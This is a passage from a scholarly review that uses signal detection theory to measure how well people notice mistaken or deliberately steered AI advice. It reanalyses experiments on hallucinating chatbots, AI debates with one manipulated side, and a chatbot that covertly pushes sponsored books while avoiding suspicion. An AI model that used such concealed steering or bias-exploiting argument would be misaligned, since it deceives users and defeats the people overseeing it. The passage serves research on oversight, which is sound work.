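A defender of the framework can reply that sensitivity is relative to a standard. Researchers can state the standard in advance, teach it to participants and score their answers against it. They can also score the same answers against several standards to see whether the conclusions change, or use only cases that the courts have settled. If some of the reference answers are wrong, researchers can at least predict the effect on the scores. Suppose a higher court would reverse 20% of the "fair" labels and 20% of the "unfair" labels. An overseer who always agreed with the higher court would score 80% hits and 20% false alarms, which gives a d' of only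 1.68 even though the overseer judged every case correctly.

This reply works for an experiment or a certification test, because the person running it can fix the standard beforehand. The objection still holds for a judge who has to decide whether an overseer missed discrimination in a contested case. A test that leaves out contested cases is easier than the job, but including them can distort the measurement, because the standard model assumes that the evidence forms two bell curves. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), which applies the model to decisions about whether online posts break a platform's rules, warns that the model gives wrong estimates of the threshold when the evidence has three peaks. Contested outputs could well form a third peak between the plainly fair and the plainly unfair ones.

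### What may move sensitivity and threshold

Langer and colleagues divide the factors that may affect sensitivity and response bias into those of the task, the system and the person. The table sorts several influences this way, including some that Laux and Ruschemeier list as causes of automation bias. The expected effects follow from signal detection theory, and experiments could contradict them.

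| Factor | Effect on sensitivity | Effect on threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Task: heavy workload | Lower, because the overseer takes in less evidence per case | Uncertain |
| Task: unfair outputs are common, and the overseer knows it | None | Lower |
| System: the screen shows each group's selection rate | Higher, if the standard is equal selection rates | None by itself |
| System: a monitor raises alerts about suspect outputs | Higher, if alerts fall mostly on unfair outputs | Lower after an alert, higher without one |
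| Person: training in the chosen standard | Higher | None by itself |
| Person: tiredness | Lower | Uncertain |
| Person: fear of blame for a wrong objection | None | Higher |

*Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes a monitor of the kind in the fourth row. At a minimum, its alerts should make users realise that they need to check an output. At best, experienced users would learn to predict which cases the system is likely to treat unfairly. Learning to predict these cases would increase users' sensitivity, but realising that an output needs checking might not. Even random alerts could prompt checks, and they would raise suspicion of fair and unfair outputs alike.

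Researchers can disagree about whether a factor affects sensitivity or response bias. Some psychologists expected greater harm to make people better at recognising discrimination, while others expected it to make them more willing to allege discrimination whether or not it had occurred. In *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) ran five studies that could separate these effects. The decisions in these studies came from a fictional panel of supervisors, but the same design would work for an automated system.

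Participants first learned a merit standard by predicting the panel's decisions on anonymous cases and then seeing the answers. Employees deserved a pay raise if the average of their three performance scores was above 3.5. After predicting 18 of 20 consecutive decisions correctly, participants reviewed 256 close calls, now with each employee's name and face, and flagged the decisions they suspected were unfair. The signal was a decision that broke the merit standard. In the first study, with 247 participants, d' was 1.66 and c was 0.15, which corresponds to flagging about 75% of the unjust decisions and 16% of the just ones.

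Harm mostly lowered the threshold, so participants flagged refusals more readily than raises, whether or not the decision was just. In the third study (487 participants), the threshold was 0.41 units lower for refusals, while sensitivity (d') was only 0.07 higher. Stereotypes about who suffers discrimination also lowered the threshold slightly when the panel refused a woman or rewarded a man, but they had no detectable effect on sensitivity. Men had somewhat higher sensitivity than women throughout, and Jakob and colleagues suspect this reflects who signs up for online studies.

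These values of d' may not measure how well participants detected discrimination. In the first study, the panel refused raises to half of the deserving women and gave them to half of the undeserving men. In the third study, its unjust decisions had nothing to do with gender, yet d' was 1.74, almost the same as before. Participants could do well by comparing each decision with the scores, without noticing that the panel favoured men.

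Jakob and colleagues separately asked participants which gender the panel favoured, on a scale from 0 (women) to 4 (men). The average rating was 3.0 for a panel that favoured men, 1.6 for one that favoured women and 2.2 for an even-handed one. So participants noticed bias in both directions, but seem to have started out expecting the panel to favour men.

In the fourth study, the panel instead placed trainees in one of two equally respected departments, and its mistakes followed gender as they had in the first study. Participants were better at spotting individual mistakes, with a d' of 2.18, but hardly noticed the pattern. They rated the kinds of mistakes that occurred as only 0.16 standard deviations more frequent than the kinds that did not, compared with 1.21 for pay raises. Jakob and colleagues suggest that stereotypes direct attention to the patterns people already expect. If the same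 holds for automated advice, users could catch many of a program's mistakes and still miss a skew they had no reason to look for.

### Believing that advice is skewed and acting on it

An overseer who believes an output is unfair may still let it through, because judging it unfair and choosing to object are separate decisions with separate thresholds. In their work on phishing, Canfield and colleagues distinguish judging whether an email is fraudulent from deciding what to do with it. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *“Utilizing” Signal Detection Theory*, similarly distinguish uncertainty about what one perceives, such as whether a scowl means anger or concentration, from the cost of responding wrongly. That cost should affect how a person responds to the scowl, but it has no bearing on whether the other person is angry.

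Suppose 20% of outputs are unfair and an overseer has a d' of 1.5. The table compares what this overseer believes with what they should do under two sets of penalties for errors, assuming that correct decisions bring no extra reward.

| Decision | Probability of unfairness required | c | Unfair outputs | Fair outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe that the output is unfair | 50% | 0.92 | 43% | 5% |
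| Object, if a wrong objection costs five times as much as a miss | 83% | 2.00 | 11% | 0.3% |
| Object, if a miss costs five times as much as a wrong objection | 17% | −0.15 | 82% | 27% |

In the second row, the overseer lets through three-quarters of the unfair outputs they recognise. In the third, the overseer objects to many outputs they think are probably fair. The evidence and the sensitivity are the same in every row. A researcher who recorded only objections might conclude from the second row that the overseer rarely noticed unfairness.

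A reviewer who notices unfairness also needs the means to act on it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an effective overseer needs to know about a risk and how to avert it, have the power to intervene, have enough self-control to carry out the intervention, and want to reduce the risk. It mentions stop buttons that don't work and workplaces that ignore the overseer's decisions. Such obstacles can make a reviewer look less discerning than they are. Reviewer B in the first section flagged 60% of tampered items and 10% of clean ones, a d' of about 1.5. If half of B's rejections never took effect, the final outcomes would show rejection rates of 30% and 5%, an apparent d' of about 1.1.

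Langer and colleagues define response bias as the tendency to report an error given the perceived evidence for one, which covers both judging that advice is unfair and deciding to act on that judgment. To separate the two, a study has to ask participants whether they think the advice is unfair and record whether they follow it. The difference between the two thresholds then shows how much suspicion doesn't lead to action. If people believe that advice is skewed but don't object, making it easier to object may help more than teaching them to recognise skew.

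### Whether a change in c is a change of mind about the evidence

Researchers commonly take an increase in d' as a sign that an overseer has become better at telling sound work from flawed work, and a change in c as a sign that the overseer has become more suspicious. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) interprets them this way in a study of language models that check recommendations. Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015) reject this inference in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, because a change in how things look to a person can also appear as a change in c.

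Visual illusions show how this can happen. Outward-pointing fins at the ends of a line make it look longer. If someone has to say whether lines are longer than ten centimetres, adding fins to all of them will produce more "yes" answers for long and short lines alike. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate both rise, so c falls while d' may stay the same. This happens because the lines look longer, even though the person is no more willing to say "yes" to a line of a given apparent length.

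The same ambiguity arises with suspicion. Suppose Reviewer B reads a warning about tampering and afterwards flags 77% of tampered items and 22% of clean ones. B may have lowered the threshold by half a unit, or may have kept it in place while every item came to look half a unit more suspicious. The rates depend only on the distances between the threshold and the two evidence curves, so both changes produce exactly the same rates. More trials would not distinguish the two explanations, and neither would confidence ratings if all the rating boundaries moved together, because the ROC curve would be the same in both cases.

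Jakob and colleagues accept this point, noting that signal detection theory counts any uniform shift in perceived evidence as response bias. Their fifth study shows how a different task can provide the missing information. Participants saw no panel decisions and decided for themselves who should get a raise. When in doubt, they tended to grant one, and this tendency was about as strong as the earlier tendency to flag refusals. So participants may have flagged refusals more often because their generous view of who deserved a raise made more refusals look unjust, rather than because they were quicker to allege discrimination once a decision looked unjust. Jakob and colleagues treat this as suggestive, because the comparison assumes that people judge merit in the same way whether or not they are also reviewing someone else's decision.

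A researcher studying automated advice could warn customers that a savings programme favours its owner, then ask them to estimate how much interest they would lose on each recommended account compared with the best alternative. If the estimates rise for all recommendations, the warning has changed how customers see the evidence. If the estimates stay the same but customers reject more recommendations, the warning has more likely changed their decision rule. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because paying people for correct acceptances should change their decision rule but might not correct a distorted impression of the evidence.

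*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares ways of presenting AI help and describes a shift in users' evidence threshold as a bias that accuracy scores can hide. Witt and colleagues' argument implies that the measured shift alone cannot show whether users now accept weaker evidence or whether the presentation makes the same evidence look stronger. An unchanged c is not conclusive either. *Decision noise* (2008) argues that people can't hold their threshold perfectly steady, and that this variation can mask real shifts. The variation also reduces measured sensitivity. If the threshold varies independently from case to case with a standard deviation of 1, a true d' of 1.5 appears as about 1.06. An overseer who applied a fairness standard strictly to one applicant and leniently to the next would therefore seem worse at recognising unfairness than they are.

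Whether advice "only" moves the threshold also depends on which cases the researcher groups together. The radiologist in the previous section lowered the threshold after an alarm and raised it when there was none. Only c changes when the scans with alarms and the scans without them are analysed separately. Across all scans, d' rises from 1.5 to about 2.3, because the alarms fall mostly on scans with tumours. A study that analysed only the cases with alarms would find a change in response bias but miss the rise in d'.

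A change that affects only the threshold can still be useful. *Who's afraid of response bias?*, a paper on consciousness research, warns that fixating on avoiding threshold effects can itself mislead researchers. If a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as in the tampering example of the previous section, an overseer who has been too reluctant to raise an alarm does better with a lower threshold, even though d' stays the same.

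## Experiments with advice that is mistaken

Researchers can test whether people notice bad advice by giving them advice that is wrong on known cases and counting how often they follow it. The errors may be a program's own mistakes or planted by the researcher, but nobody is trying to move the participants towards a hidden goal. Researchers often count following right advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm. With this coding, a negative c means that people readily accept advice.

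### Guidance that is right half the time

Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, showed 295 people 80 faces online and asked which were real and which synthetic. A card next to each face gave a prediction, which some participants were told came from an AI and others were told came from humans. The researchers had made up the predictions, and half were wrong. They paired each face with a correct prediction for some participants and a wrong one for others, so the faces with wrong predictions were no harder than the rest.

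Participants gave the answer on the card 76% of the time when it was right and 43% of the time when it was wrong. Their average d' was 0.90 and their average c was −0.28. The supposed source of the guidance made no significant difference. When it was attributed to AI, d' was 0.87 and c was −0.32, and when it was attributed to humans, d' was 0.94 and c was −0.27.

Pearson and colleagues define hits and false alarms by whether the guidance was correct, and the two agreement rates alone give a c of −0.26. The negative c therefore measures a tendency to give the answer on the card, whichever answer that was, although Pearson and colleagues interpret it as a tendency to answer "real".

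Pearson and colleagues also conclude that participants used the guidance strategically, because they followed it more often when it was right. But a person who ignored the cards could show the same pattern. At 67% accuracy, the figure Pearson and colleagues use for people without guidance, that person would agree with 67% of the right cards and 33% of the wrong ones, for a d' of 0.88 and a c of 0. Compared with this baseline, the guidance did not change sensitivity but shifted about one answer in ten towards the card's advice. Accuracy stayed at 66% because these shifts corrected answers about as often as they introduced errors.

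This comparison is weak because the experiment had no group without guidance, so the baseline comes from an earlier study. In that study, average accuracy on the 80 faces chosen for the experiment was about 72%, which corresponds to a d' of 1.17. If that is the better baseline, the guidance also lowered sensitivity.

Participants' accounts of how they used the cards give some support to this second interpretation. The values of d' and c in the table are calculated from each group's average rates.

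| Participant's account | Followed right guidance | Followed wrong guidance | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always used it | 74% | 50% | 0.64 | −0.32 |
| Sometimes used it | 77% | 43% | 0.92 | −0.28 |
| Read it but did not use it | 74% | 35% | 1.03 | −0.13 |

The figures in the first row are consistent with people copying the card on about a quarter of the faces and judging 66% of the others correctly. Copying useless advice lowers d' as well as c, because the copied answers don't depend on the face. But participants chose how much to use the guidance, and people who are bad at judging faces may have relied on it more.

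Pearson and colleagues emphasise that, among participants given AI guidance, those with fewer fears about AI had a lower d'. A questionnaire after the task measured hopes and fears about AI separately. In the group with AI guidance, d' was 0.19 lower for each point towards fewer fears on the five-point scale. For an average member of that group, this is a drop in accuracy from 66% to about 63%. Hopes showed no such relationship, and neither score predicted d' in the group with human guidance. Pearson and colleagues suggest that AI guidance may be uniquely placed to bias people.

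That seems too strong. A significant slope in one group and a non-significant slope in the other don't establish that the slopes differ, and the two groups had similar sensitivity overall. If people with fewer fears had just copied the AI more, their c should also have been lower, but attitudes to AI did not significantly predict c. Trust can also help when the aid is better. When Carragher and colleagues (2024) asked people to match faces with help from a simulated facial recognition system, those with more trust in automation gained more from it. Whether trust helps or harms presumably depends on how good the advice is, since people have nothing to gain from guidance that is right half the time.

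Participants' confidence only slightly distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. Pearson and colleagues measured this with meta-d', which expresses how well confidence separates right from wrong answers on the same scale as d'. Meta-d' was 0.09 with human guidance and 0.13 with AI guidance. These values are only about a tenth to a seventh of the corresponding d', although the researchers interpreted them as fair insight because they were positive.

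### Advice compared with a second opinion

Most advice is right more often than a coin. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, the AI was right between 52% and 87% of the time. To calculate what people lose by accepting only 34% of the right advice they disagree with, and 20% of the wrong advice, Berger and colleagues use a simple model. Let p be a person's accuracy without help, a the AI's accuracy, and H and F the shares of right and wrong advice that the person accepts after disagreeing. If people never abandon an answer that the AI shares, then

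accuracy with advice = p·a + p(1 − a)(1 − F) + (1 − p)a·H

The first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the person is right and rejects the AI's wrong advice. The third covers cases where the person is wrong and accepts the AI's correct advice.

Calculating H and F requires knowing what people thought before they saw the advice. Six datasets recorded this. The other four compared separate groups with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues inferred acceptance case by case. Suppose 40% of unaided people disagree with the AI about a review and only 30% of advised people do. The advice seems to have moved 10 of every 40 people who would have disagreed, so the acceptance rate is 25%. Berger and colleagues set the rate to zero if the unaided group unanimously agreed with the AI or the advised group moved away from it.

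Both rules can distort the results. Unanimous agreement is more likely when the AI is right, so the first rule lowers H more than F. If people truly accepted 40% of all advice, but unaided people unanimously agreed with the AI on 20% of the cases where it was right and on none where it was wrong, H would be measured as 32% and F as 40%, giving a d' of −0.21 when the true d' is zero. The second rule inflates acceptance because it counts chance movements towards the AI but sets those away from it to zero. This matters most when few people judged each case, as with the hotel reviews, which had five unaided judgements each.

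In the two colonoscopy datasets, doctors recorded their first judgements at least two weeks before they saw the advice, so some of the apparent acceptance may be doctors changing their minds for other reasons. Berger and colleagues also count the AI as wrong when its answer was "unsure", as it was for 65% of the true news headlines. Someone who ignored an "unsure" and believed a true headline would therefore appear to have rejected mistaken advice.

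The alternative that Berger and colleagues tested never shows the AI's answer to anyone. A person and the AI judge the case independently, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person, who also judges without help, breaks the tie. This replaces the judgement about the advice with another judgement about the case:

accuracy with aggregation = p·a + p(1 − a)p + (1 − p)a·p

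The formula assumes that the three judgements are independent and that both people are equally accurate. For the actual comparison, Berger and colleagues used the recorded judgements of every possible pair of unaided people for each case, so no such teams worked together.

| Judgement | People | AI right | Cases needing a second person | Gain over advice (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
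| Genuine or deceptive hotel reviews | 80 | 87% | 49% | 6.7 |
| Rearrest of offenders | 271 | 67% | 38% | 5.8 |
| Skin lesions, 20 dermatologists | 20 | 83% | 35% | 4.7 |
| Deepfake videos | 304 | 78% | 42% | 4.6 |
| Skin lesions, 109 dermatologists | 109 | 80% | 33% | 3.3 |
| True or false headlines | 241 | 52% | 48% | 3.0 |
| Colonoscopy, experts | 10 | 79% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Sentiment of book reviews | 91 | 84% | 22% | 2.2 |
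| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 11 | 79% | 25% | 1.1 |
| Sentiment of beer reviews | 92 | 84% | 30% | 0.3 |

Aggregation did better in all ten datasets, though in four of them the 95% interval for the gain included zero. The estimated gain across all ten was 4.5 points.

Suppose people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. If advised people accept right advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time, the average rates, they reach 75% accuracy, while aggregation reaches 83%. If they kept their d' of 0.43 but used the best threshold, they would accept nearly all the advice and reach 80%, about the same as the AI alone. To match aggregation while rejecting 80% of the wrong advice, they would have to accept 64% of the right advice, which takes a d' of about 1.2.

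Copying the AI is sometimes better than aggregation. By the two formulas, this happens when the AI's odds of being right exceed the square of a person's odds. People who are right 70% of the time have odds of 2.3 to 1, so the AI would need odds above 5.4 to 1, or an accuracy of about 85%. For hotel reviews, where people were right 51% of the time, an accuracy of 52% would be enough, and the AI's was 87%. For book reviews, where people were right 88% of the time, the AI would have to exceed 98%. Berger and colleagues also compared aggregation with 16 conditions of more elaborate AI help, and aggregation did worse in three of them, all with hotel reviews. Aggregation also did slightly worse than advice when the second person came from the least accurate third.

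People who were better at the task were not systematically better at telling right advice from wrong. Berger and colleagues blame the poor results of advice on both weak discrimination and too little acceptance, but their averages suggest that too little acceptance was the main problem. Out of 100 cases, the AI disagreed with the first person in 34, and was right in 21 of these and wrong in 13. The second person in the aggregation scheme sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. If we treat siding with the AI as accepting its advice, this gives a d' of 0.48 and a c of −0.31, compared with 0.43 and +0.63 for people who saw the advice. So the second person was hardly any better at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, but sided with it much more often. This let more of the AI's mistakes through, but helped overall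 because the AI was usually right. The comparison is rough because these are averages over very different tasks.

### Polite and neutral chatbots

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, tested whether a chatbot's politeness affects how readily people accept its made-up answers. They gave 196 students at a university and a military academy 30 hard four-choice questions. Of these, 76 worked alone, 68 had a simulated chatbot with a neutral tone, and 52 had one with a polite tone. The chatbot was right on 21 questions and gave detailed but made-up answers to the other 9. For example, it credited Hearst Castle to a fictitious Italian immigrant. Students learned after each question whether they had answered correctly.

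Choosing the chatbot's answer was a hit if the answer was right and a false alarm if it was invented. Pak and colleagues report hit rates of 64% with the neutral chatbot and 62% with the polite one, and false-alarm rates of 25% and 20%. Sensitivity, measured with A', was 0.79 with the neutral chatbot and 0.80 with the polite one. Bias, measured with B'' on a scale from −1 (accepts readily) to +1 (cautious), was 0.10 with the neutral chatbot and 0.20 with the polite one. They conclude that politeness made students modestly better at recognising invented answers and more cautious about accepting answers.

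The published rates don't fit the quiz scores, however. Students who accepted 62% of the polite chatbot's right answers and avoided 80% of its invented ones could score at most about 67%, even if they answered correctly every time they avoided an invented answer. They scored 69%. The rates do fit if they are shares of all 30 questions. Recalculating them as shares of the 21 right answers and the 9 invented ones gives the following rates.

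| Chatbot | Right answers accepted | Inventions accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 91% | 83% | 0.40 | −1.17 |
| Polite | 89% | 67% | 0.77 | −0.82 |

If this reading is correct, students caught one in six invented answers with the neutral chatbot and one in three with the polite one, while accepting nearly as many of the polite chatbot's right answers. This gain in sensitivity is larger than the published one. The effect on bias becomes less certain, because the change in c still indicates more caution, but B'' would go from −0.28 to −0.37, which indicates less. Either way, both groups accepted most of what the chatbot told them. This was reasonable, since students working alone scored only 39%. A student who accepted every answer would have scored 70%, slightly more than either group did.

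Pak and colleagues suspect that politeness made students pay more attention, because those with the polite chatbot rated the task as more mentally demanding. Ratings of trust in the chatbot did not differ significantly. But the polite answers may also have differed in content. The researchers had a commercial chatbot rewrite each answer with politeness markers such as "with respect", and in the Hearst Castle example the polite version of the invented answer ended by recommending further inquiry, which a reader could take as a reason for doubt. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could have people who don't know the study's purpose rate how plausible each version sounds, and keep only the pairs rated about equally plausible.

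### How an aid's reliability changes its users

A user's willingness to accept advice should depend on how often the aid is right. Zijlstra and Payne (2025), in *Effects of trust and perceived self-efficacy on aided judgement*, tested this at the University of Bath. Participants made judgements about language with the help of a fictional text-editing aid, whose reliability varied between groups. Signal detection bias, here the propensity to accept the aid's advice, differed significantly between the groups. It also differed for participants who had trusted similar systems before the task, but Zijlstra and Payne found no such effect for people's belief in their own ability.

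The article grew out of *Automated Assistance and Perceptions of Trust and Confidence* (2022), a doctoral thesis with five experiments in which people chose the better of two sentences or judged whether a single sentence was correct. Nobody told users whether the aid had been right, but those with more reliable aids still accepted more advice, so people can form an impression of an aid's quality without feedback. They may not have spotted its individual mistakes, because the aid also displayed its estimate of how likely each suggestion was to be correct. People used even a highly reliable aid less than its accuracy warranted.

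Under the rule for the best threshold, people should accept suggestions more readily when an aid is more reliable, which means they will miss a larger share of its mistakes. Suppose two editors each have a d' of 1.5 for telling right suggestions from wrong ones, and both kinds of error are equally serious. One uses an aid that is right 70% of the time and should catch 57% of its mistakes. The other uses an aid that is right 90% of the time and should catch only 24%. Out of 100 suggestions, 13 mistakes get past the first editor and 8 past the second, so the better aid leads to better text even though its user looks much less vigilant.

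*Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a 2018 doctoral thesis, compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time, and found that the two more accurate aids improved people's sensitivity. This is consistent with the Bath result if sensitivity here means how well the person and the aid together classify the cases, rather than how well the person recognises the aid's mistakes.

Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, report an experiment on detecting conflicts between aircraft that included a condition without an aid. Compared with unaided people, people with an aid were more accurate when it was right and made more errors when it was wrong. When they answered correctly despite wrong advice, they took longer than on matching cases without an aid. Aids that were right 75% of the time had smaller effects. The unaided condition shows that some of the errors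 came from the advice, which a comparison of two advised groups cannot establish.

### Mistakes that nobody aimed at the user

Because researchers know which advice is wrong, these experiments can measure both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. They can also test whether a change in the adviser affects users' sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell wrong advice from correct advice, or only how often they accept advice. However, the results apply to the mistakes in the experiment, which researchers did not choose for their ability to fool a particular user.

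Pearson and colleagues used only faces that people in the earlier study had classified correctly between 64% and 84% of the time. Someone who wanted people to believe a wrong card would choose from the excluded faces. Suppose people without guidance judge only 40% of some set of faces correctly, and the cards bias them as strongly as before (c = −0.28). They would then follow wrong guidance about 70% of the time instead of 43%. The average participant would be no more gullible than before, but the chosen faces would lack the evidence that usually protects people from wrong guidance.

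Some accidental mistakes already match errors that people make on their own. In the data of Berger and colleagues, the second person agreed with more than half of the AI's wrong answers without having seen them. An adviser with information about which errors people share could concentrate on those. The wrong answers in the politeness experiment are closer to deliberate deception, because Pak and colleagues asked a chatbot for incorrect answers that sounded plausible. But these answers had no purpose beyond being wrong, they were given for randomly chosen questions, and students found out immediately whether they had answered correctly.

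Steered advice can be free of mistakes. A shopping assistant can describe every product accurately and still list its owner's products first or leave out a cheaper one. An experiment that scores only responses to false statements would record no error for a customer who follows this advice.

People would not necessarily do worse against steered advice in every respect. An adviser with a goal keeps pushing in the same direction, which can leave a pattern that random mistakes do not, and a user who suspects a motive may know where to look. People's sensitivity to accidental mistakes is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on their sensitivity to steering.

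## Experiments with advice that is steered on purpose

Steered advice can be free of mistakes, so researchers can't find it by looking for errors. They have to create it by giving an AI system a goal that participants don't know about. To measure whether people notice, researchers also need noise trials, in which other people do the same task with an adviser that has no hidden goal.

Suppose 22% of steered users report steering. Then d' is 1.55 if 1% of unsteered users would also report it, and zero if 22% would.

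### Debates with one manipulated side

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked people to judge debates between two language models. The set-up comes from a proposal to supervise AI by having two systems argue for opposite answers and a person pick the winner, on the assumption that the truth is easier to defend. Here, one model accused the culprit in a detective story and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each of the 369 judges read one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus for choosing the model that accused the culprit.

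In most of the debates, one side argued in a style meant to exploit a common weakness in human judgement. The researchers used four styles and applied each equally often to the right and wrong sides. Manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

After giving their verdicts, judges rated how noticeable any biased debating had been.

| Manipulation | Judges | Reported bias | Named the manipulated side | Also named the style |
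|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 48.6% | – | – |
| Leaning on the opening facts | 74 | 56.8% | 32.4% | 8.1% |
| Faulty reasoning | 76 | 53.9% | 23.7% | 7.9% |
| Technical-sounding language | 75 | 49.3% | 28.0% | 8.0% |
| Needless length | 72 | 61.1% | 34.7% | 20.8% |
| All four styles | 297 | 55.2% | 29.6% | 11.1% |

Of the 297 people who read a manipulated debate, 164 (55%) reported bias, but so did 35 of the 72 (49%) who read an unmanipulated one. The hit rate alone would therefore overstate how well people notice manipulation. Together, the two rates give a d' of about 0.17 and a c of −0.05. Shown one debate of each kind, a judge with this sensitivity would pick out the manipulated one about 55% of the time. The 95% interval for d' runs from roughly −0.16 to 0.49, so judges may have had no sensitivity. The upper end corresponds to picking the right debate 64% of the time.

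Some features of the design may have lowered the measured sensitivity. Each judge gave only one answer, and pooling answers from people with different thresholds makes them look less sensitive. The researchers had also told both models to win, so even the unmanipulated debates were not neutral. The questionnaire explained that arguing for one suspect did not count as bias, but judges may still have counted it.

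The threshold was also very lax. Liu and colleagues used a seven-point scale from "Not at all" to "Extremely", and seem to have counted every answer above "Not at all" as a report of bias. Counting only the higher ratings would give further points on the ROC curve, and might show that strong suspicions were more often correct than slight ones.

Of the 164 judges who reported bias in a manipulated debate, 88 correctly named the manipulated side. The detection tables don't give the number who named the wrong side, so this result is hard to interpret. If the other 76 all named the wrong side, judges did barely better than chance. But if most of them answered "both", "neither" or "not sure", which the questionnaire allowed, judges who chose a side were usually right.

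Only 33 judges also identified the style, and 15 of them had read a debate with needless length. For the other three styles, 29% of the judges who had named the right side (18 of 63) chose the right description, compared with the 25% expected from picking one of the four descriptions at random. Length looks easier to recognise, but this may again be response bias. If people tend to accuse any debater of using too many words, they will be right whenever length is the manipulation.

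Judges who noticed bias did not give significantly better verdicts: they were right 54% of the time, compared with 48% for those who noticed nothing. Judges who named the manipulated side were right 52% of the time, compared with 51% for everyone else. The manipulated side was right in half of the debates, so a judge who spotted every manipulation and always voted against that side would still be right only half the time. To gain from noticing, a judge has to discount the style and then weigh the evidence again.

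Judges who named the manipulated side as the more biased one voted for it less often than everyone else (48% compared with 63%). Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising bias may lead people to discount an argument. But judges answered the question about bias after their verdict, so their verdict could also have influenced their answer. Among judges who reported bias, 42 of the 103 who had voted for the manipulated side (41%) named it as the more biased one, compared with 46 of the 61 who had voted against it (75%). This pattern would appear if people tended to call the side they had just rejected biased. An experimenter could check by asking a random half of the judges about bias before the verdict, although the question would make those judges more alert to bias.

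### When the comparison group is steered too

Many people will encounter steered advice while shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular readers of e-books choose a book from an online catalogue. The participants believed they would receive the book they chose. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the books on display as sponsored. One group used a search engine, and the other four groups used a chatbot.

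In both placement groups, the sponsored books came first but had neutral descriptions. In the persuasion group, the chatbot also tried to talk shoppers into choosing them. In the concealed group, it did so while trying to avoid suspicion. In the labelled group, the researchers warned shoppers about the promotion and labelled the promoted books "Sponsored".

Afterwards, shoppers said whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the system had favoured. The d' values in the table are calculated as if the chat placement group were a set of noise trials.

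| Group | Shoppers | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Share of named books that were sponsored | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement | 402 | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24% | – |
| Chat, placement | 403 | 26.8% | 10.7% | 38% | – |
| Chat, persuasion | 404 | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80% | 0.48 |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | 403 | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68% | 0.19 |
| Chat, labelled persuasion | 400 | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87% | 0.99 |

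These values are rough estimates because the experiment had no group without promotion. Putting sponsored books first also steers people, so a shopper in the placement group who reported bias was arguably right. If only 8% of shoppers would report bias in a chatbot that promoted nothing, d' for the persuasion group would be 0.64 instead of 0.48. The placement group can substitute for a group without promotion only to the extent that shoppers didn't notice the placement. Most apparently didn't notice it. Of the books they named as favoured, 38% were sponsored (the 95% interval starts at 23%), compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

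When shoppers in the persuasion group reported bias, 80% of the books they named were sponsored. Salvi and colleagues combine whether shoppers reported bias and which books they named into one detection score. The score is the share of named books that were sponsored, or zero for anyone who reported no bias. The persuasion group scored 17.9% and the concealed group 9.5%, which the researchers describe as nearly invisible influence.

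This score depends on the threshold as well as on sensitivity. A shopper who had a faint suspicion but answered "no" gets the same zero as one who had none. The persuasion group's score of 17.9% can't be compared with chance, because shoppers could answer "no" instead of naming a book. If every shopper had been required to name one, a group that had noticed nothing would have scored about 20% by guessing. Nartker and colleagues put a follow-up question to people who denied seeing the line. A similar question here would show how much the shoppers who answered "no" had noticed.

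Concealment made the steering harder to notice and less effective. Compared with placement alone, open persuasion raised the share of shoppers who chose a sponsored book by 34 percentage points and concealed persuasion by 14. Concealment therefore removed about three-fifths of the extra influence, and d' fell by about the same proportion, from 0.48 to 0.19. These estimates are too rough to show that influence and detectability always fall together. The rate of reported bias was not significantly higher in the concealed group than in the placement groups, so people may have had no sensitivity to concealed persuasion, even though it still changed many choices.

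Some shoppers who chose a sponsored book may have recognized the sales talk and wanted the book anyway. The researchers assigned sponsorship at random, so the sponsored book was sometimes the best match.

### A label and a warning together

Bias reports were most common in the labelled group, and its d' of 0.99 is twice that of the unlabelled persuasion group. This difference may not mean that labels improve people's ability to detect steering, because the false-alarm rate comes from shoppers in the placement group, who had received no warning. A warning could make people more likely to report bias in any chatbot, including an honest one.

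To separate the two effects, the experiment would need another group that saw the same warning and labels but used a chatbot that described every book evenly. The published rates are compatible with at least three results from that group. If 11% of those shoppers reported bias, the label would have raised sensitivity to 0.99. If 23% did, sensitivity would still be 0.48 and the label would only have lowered the threshold for reporting bias. If 40% did, the labelled shoppers would have had no ability to tell a pushy chatbot from an even-handed one.

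Of the books that shoppers named, 87% were sponsored when there were labels and 80% when there were none, a difference that was not significant. If the label had only lowered the threshold, the extra reports would have come from people with weaker evidence, and the share should have fallen. So the label probably did give people information. But anyone could name the promoted books by reading the labels, without recognising anything persuasive in how the chatbot described them.

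Surprisingly, 60% of the shoppers who saw labels reported no bias, even though they had also been warned. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the labels but did not connect them to the chatbot's advice. Alternatively, shoppers may have taken "bias" to mean hidden favouritism, and so did not count promotion that the system openly declared. If so, their "no" was reasonable and it would be a mistake to score it as a miss.

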